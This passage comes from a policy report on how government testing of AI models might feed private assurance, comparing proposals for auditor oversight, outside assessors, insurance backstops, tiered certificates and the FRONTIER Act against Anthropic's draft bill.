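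CAISI's work avoids one weakness of the PIP and MAX certificates, because its own staff test the models. But outsiders can't read the results, so a hospital considering a model today is in a position more like that of the surgeons who used PIP implants than that of the Cleveland Clinic when it considered Aduhelm. If a developer announced that its model had done well in a secret government test of hacking ability, a buyer would have even less information than Capital BlueCross had, because there would be no summary to read.

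### Limits of the cases

These cases are famous because something went wrong or people argued in public, so they can't show how often relying on an approval does harm. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year by the route Theranos used, and almost none leads to a trial or a congressional report. If buyers read 1,000 clearances too broadly and 999 of the products happened to work, the records would show one scandal and omit the other mistakes. The records also leave out buyers who ignored an approval, paid for their own tests and learned nothing new. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of approvals and a count of how many buyers checked each product. The case of the bogus products that obtained Energy Star certification comes closer to measuring a rate, but it concerns the certifier's mistakes, not the buyers'.

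The testimony has its own bias. People who sue have a reason to say they relied on a mark, and executives under investigation have a reason to say the regulator knew everything. Also, by the time an inquiry considers what a buyer should have noticed, everyone already knows what went wrong.

The cases also do not establish what buyers would have done without the approval. Patients would not have tested the silicone anyway, and PIP could not legally have sold them the implants without a CE mark. Only in the Lion Air case is there evidence that a buyer considered a specific precaution and dropped it after the manufacturer cited the regulators. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of features that occurred together. Aduhelm had published evidence, a high price, open disagreement and a payer with its own experts. Any one of these might have been enough to make Medicare question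 paying for the drug, or all four might have been necessary.

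## Proposals for linking government evaluation to private assurance

Researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed ways to turn government testing into assurance that outsiders can use. Many of the proposers would sell the new checks or have to undergo them, and every plan depends on an assumption about whether government checks displace private ones.

### Inspecting the private auditors

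Brundage and colleagues would leave auditing to private firms and create an "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialties. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to developers and observe a cooling-off period when moving between the industry and auditing. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor.

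Staff of the product-testing company UL Solutions and the insurer AIUC helped write the paper. Both companies could sell more if audits became routine.

The plan assumes that public inspection makes private audits better and more valuable. The Gujarat experiment and the studies of PCAOB inspections both support this assumption, which gives the plan the best evidence of any proposal discussed here. But the law already required the polluting plants and listed companies in those studies to buy audits, and most places do not require AI developers to do so.

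To create the missing demand, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. An auditor's approval would then have some of the value of a regulatory licence, and that kind of value apparently led rating agencies to loosen their standards. The inspector would therefore need to be good at catching lenient auditors, and protected enough from politicians that a fall in reported failures meant audits had improved. Accreditation could also push out small evaluators.

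### Outside assessors for a federal decision

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, notes that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that nobody outside this process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order also lacks criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access, so no one can check whether officials were right to include one company and leave out another.

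Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. Agencies whose staff hold security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. NIST would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

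The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but points out that the centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff. The centres would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and several already work with the agencies that run the benchmarking.

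A second assessor can still add information, as rating agencies could for American bank supervisors. Liu's assessors would displace little private testing, because customers and insurers can't run classified cyber tests. But they also wouldn't give buyers any results. The published criteria for trusted partners are the only part of the plan that outsiders could use directly.

### Who builds the tests

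A government evaluator can write its own tests, buy them or borrow them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin School, compare four approaches:

- A government institute develops the test itself. This protects secrets and keeps developers at a distance, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up other evaluators.
- The institute develops the test with contractors, gaining their expertise at the cost of more coordination.
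- Public bodies, foundations or AI companies pay a third party to develop the test independently. More groups learn to build tests and can repeat one another's work, though the government has less control over quality.
- The AI company develops the test. It has the skills and full access to the model, but it also has an interest in a good score.

The memo offers nine criteria for choosing who should build a test, including the expertise it needs, whether it involves secrets, how urgent it is, how much access to the model the test's developers need, and what it costs. The first step is to find out who could build the test, and the second is to decide who among them should. For example, a set of questions about laboratory technique in biology needs specialists but often no security clearance, and it can work for any model, so a grant to a university might suit it. A test built on secret files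 about engineered pathogens has to stay close to government. If a serious danger is near and no test exists, the fastest capable group should build one.

Thurnherr and colleagues worry about crowding out, and criticize the first approach for not encouraging other evaluators. They recommend public tools, accreditation and help for evaluators in getting access to models, and hope that the market will eventually sustain itself. Trager and two others in the group also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two proposals are less independent than they look.

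The evidence for paying outsiders is indirect. The Gujarat experiment changed who paid the auditors, but it made three other changes at the same time. Private testers who can borrow a public test save money, which may make their own testing worthwhile. Government evaluators borrow tests too. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that CAISI relied on nine widely used public benchmarks and one test of its own to rank the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

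Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government choose the risks to test for, private evaluators build and run the tests, and officials interpret the findings and pass them to other agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. This would give most of the work to firms like Scale, which builds and runs evaluations. Scale has worked this way with CAISI since February 2025, and says the framework needs no new law or agency.

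Scale would profit from the plan, and its customers include the developers whose models it would test. Meta, which builds its own models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. Official demand would probably make private evaluators grow, as the plan assumes, but the evaluators would be working for the government, and nothing in the plan requires officials to give insurers or hospitals the results. The extra work could also draw scarce specialists away from private clients.

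DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, by contrast, wants the free market to produce a standard set of tests, which it agrees would benefit the industry. The editors warn that compulsory tests before release would slow American developers and might help the largest ones use regulation against open-source rivals. The company teaches people to build AI products, so it has some interest in light rules.

The newsletter doesn't explain who would pay for the market's tests. Car insurers had enough at stake to pay for crash tests, but most AI insurers don't yet price the risk. Sellers also have reason to keep poor results quiet. The warning about speed would be a stronger argument against compulsory approval than against the current American system, which is voluntary.

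### Using insurers and certifiers

Insurers benefit from making their customers safer. The Institute for Law and AI explains that lower risk lets an insurer charge less and win more business, and that the insurer gains from every accident avoided once it has sold a policy. Car insurers therefore offer safety training and devices that monitor driving.

Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Two of Allen's four policy measures would connect the government to private assurance. One is a staged federal backstop, in which the government would take on part of the largest losses. The other is to license organisations that verify AI systems and to speed up work on standards.

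A backstop could increase or reduce testing. The insurer whose 1,000 customers share a model faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a flaw that costs $1 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. A test that reliably found the flaw in time to fix it would be worth up to $20 million to the insurer. If the government paid all losses above $100 million, the insurer's expected loss would fall to $2 million, and the test would be worth no more than that. If the insurer instead kept a tenth of the losses above $100 million, the test would be worth up to $3.8 million.

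A government backstop for AI insurance could weaken insurers' checks on AI developers, as deposit insurance weakened depositors' checks on banks. But without a backstop, insurers may well refuse to cover AI, and then they would not test anything. The backstop probably does the most good if insurers still bear a substantial share of the largest losses and must see evidence of testing before they sell a policy.

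Papakonstantinou and colleagues would rely on a certificate that has no connection to government testing. Independent certifiers would award it in tiers, as LEED does for green buildings. A building collects partial credits for energy, water, materials and other features, and can reach one of four levels without a perfect score in any of them. An AI product would earn the lowest tier mostly with evidence that responsible developers already produce. The higher tiers would require evidence that the product helps people in actual use.

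They answer the objection that law should do this job by arguing that regulation sets a minimum but arrives slowly, and a certificate can work in the meantime. They also give a good reason for confidential assessment: a developer that publishes its product's weaknesses helps competitors and anyone who wants to sue, while a rival that publishes little avoids this risk.

The certificate is supposed to encourage private testing, because firms put effort into what certifiers measure. Refrigerator makers improved efficiency to earn the Energy Star label, but many stopped just above the threshold. A certificate with several tiers would give AI developers more thresholds to aim for. If the lowest tier relied on existing evidence, it would mostly identify firms that were already careful, which is the same selection effect. If the supporting evidence stayed confidential, buyers would see only the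 mark, as most surgeons did when they chose PIP breast implants.

### Licensed or registered evaluators

Members of Congress disagree about how much control the government should have over private evaluators. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, probably a handful of companies.

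Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the company's safety framework, management and safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable, which the bill defines as outweighed by the model's expected benefits. This assessment would cover the whole organisation, whereas CAISI tests single models.

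In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico had obtained. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, describes the main terms.

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a licence, which the Under Secretary can revoke | Organisations on a Commerce Department register |
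| Who hires the evaluator | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | The developer, which may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Regular reports | At least every six months | Periodic evaluations |
| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, at the department's request |
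| State laws | No new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

Supporters of licensing say it avoids writing technical standards into law. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for staying flexible as the technology changes. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, likes the competition between licensed verifiers and the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. A Fathom staff member is also listed on the paper by Brundage and colleagues.

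A verifier loses its licence if models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, unless it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as engineers in Gujarat re-measured the auditors' readings. These rules give buyers more reason to trust an evaluator than registration alone does.

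Licensing needs a capable office, though. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill on this point, and CAISI's small budget and departing directors show why it matters. There may also be few organisations to license, because applicants must demonstrate independence from the AI industry, which could be difficult for testers paid by developers. The duty to hire a verifier cannot begin until one with room for a client is licensed, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. Specialists could still work as subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on verifiers' numbers, capacity and independence.

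Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by CNA, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model before defending the decision in court, particularly when an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

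Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a safeguard against abuse. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. Cimino also said the company was working on requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", and would revise the clause on state laws.

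Both versions let the developer choose its evaluator, which was the underlying problem in Gujarat. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are struggling with the same problem. Matt Schruers, a panelist who heads a technology trade group, raised the more basic problem that lawmakers have yet to define what an AI audit would measure.

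The FRONTIER Act would also connect test results to government decisions. If the Commerce Secretary has published relevant test methods, the Secretary would have to apply them before making the finding required for a final order. A temporary order could come first, but it would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Investors would find this easier to predict than the restrictions of June 2026.

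Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 when the new Congress begins. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Trahan's outline of 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic's proposal remains a private draft that no member of Congress has introduced.

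Other bills may overtake both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

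### Detail, scope, expiry and legal protection

The proposals differ most in what a buyer could read. Under Liu's plan the benchmark and the results stay classified, and under Scale's the government decides who learns what. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would give buyers a tier. The FRONTIER Act would make the developer publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days, and explain the redactions. The Act's disclosures would come closest to the Fed's bank results and the FDA's papers on Aduhelm. How much buyers learned would depend on the redactions, because a developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Officials could challenge a redaction, but buyers could not.

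A report that states its scope should also make readers less likely to mistake a narrow pass for a general one. The bill requires verifiers to describe what they examined, over what period, by which methods and with what limits on their access. A tier or a seal can't convey this. Readers may still ignore a statement of scope, as Capital BlueCross appears to have done with Theranos's herpes test, so a sentence on the front page naming the untested risks would be more useful than a full account in an annex.

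Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for example when a developer changes the model. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer holds. These updates go to the Under Secretary and the developer, but the Act's publication clause covers only regular reports, so a hospital could go on relying on a withdrawn finding for about six months. Extending the clause to the updates would fix this with little extra effort.

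Legal protection changes how carefully evaluators work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An insurer that paid for $1 billion of damaged property could recover nothing from a careless verifier. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky business that has few verifiers, but the threat of losing the licence would have to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits provide for other auditors. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they followed established good practice, and want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable.

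The immunity clause covers the verifier but not the developer. If lawmakers extended it to developers who received a good report, developers would want the report for the immunity as well as the findings, and those with the weakest safety work would have the most to gain from a lenient verifier.
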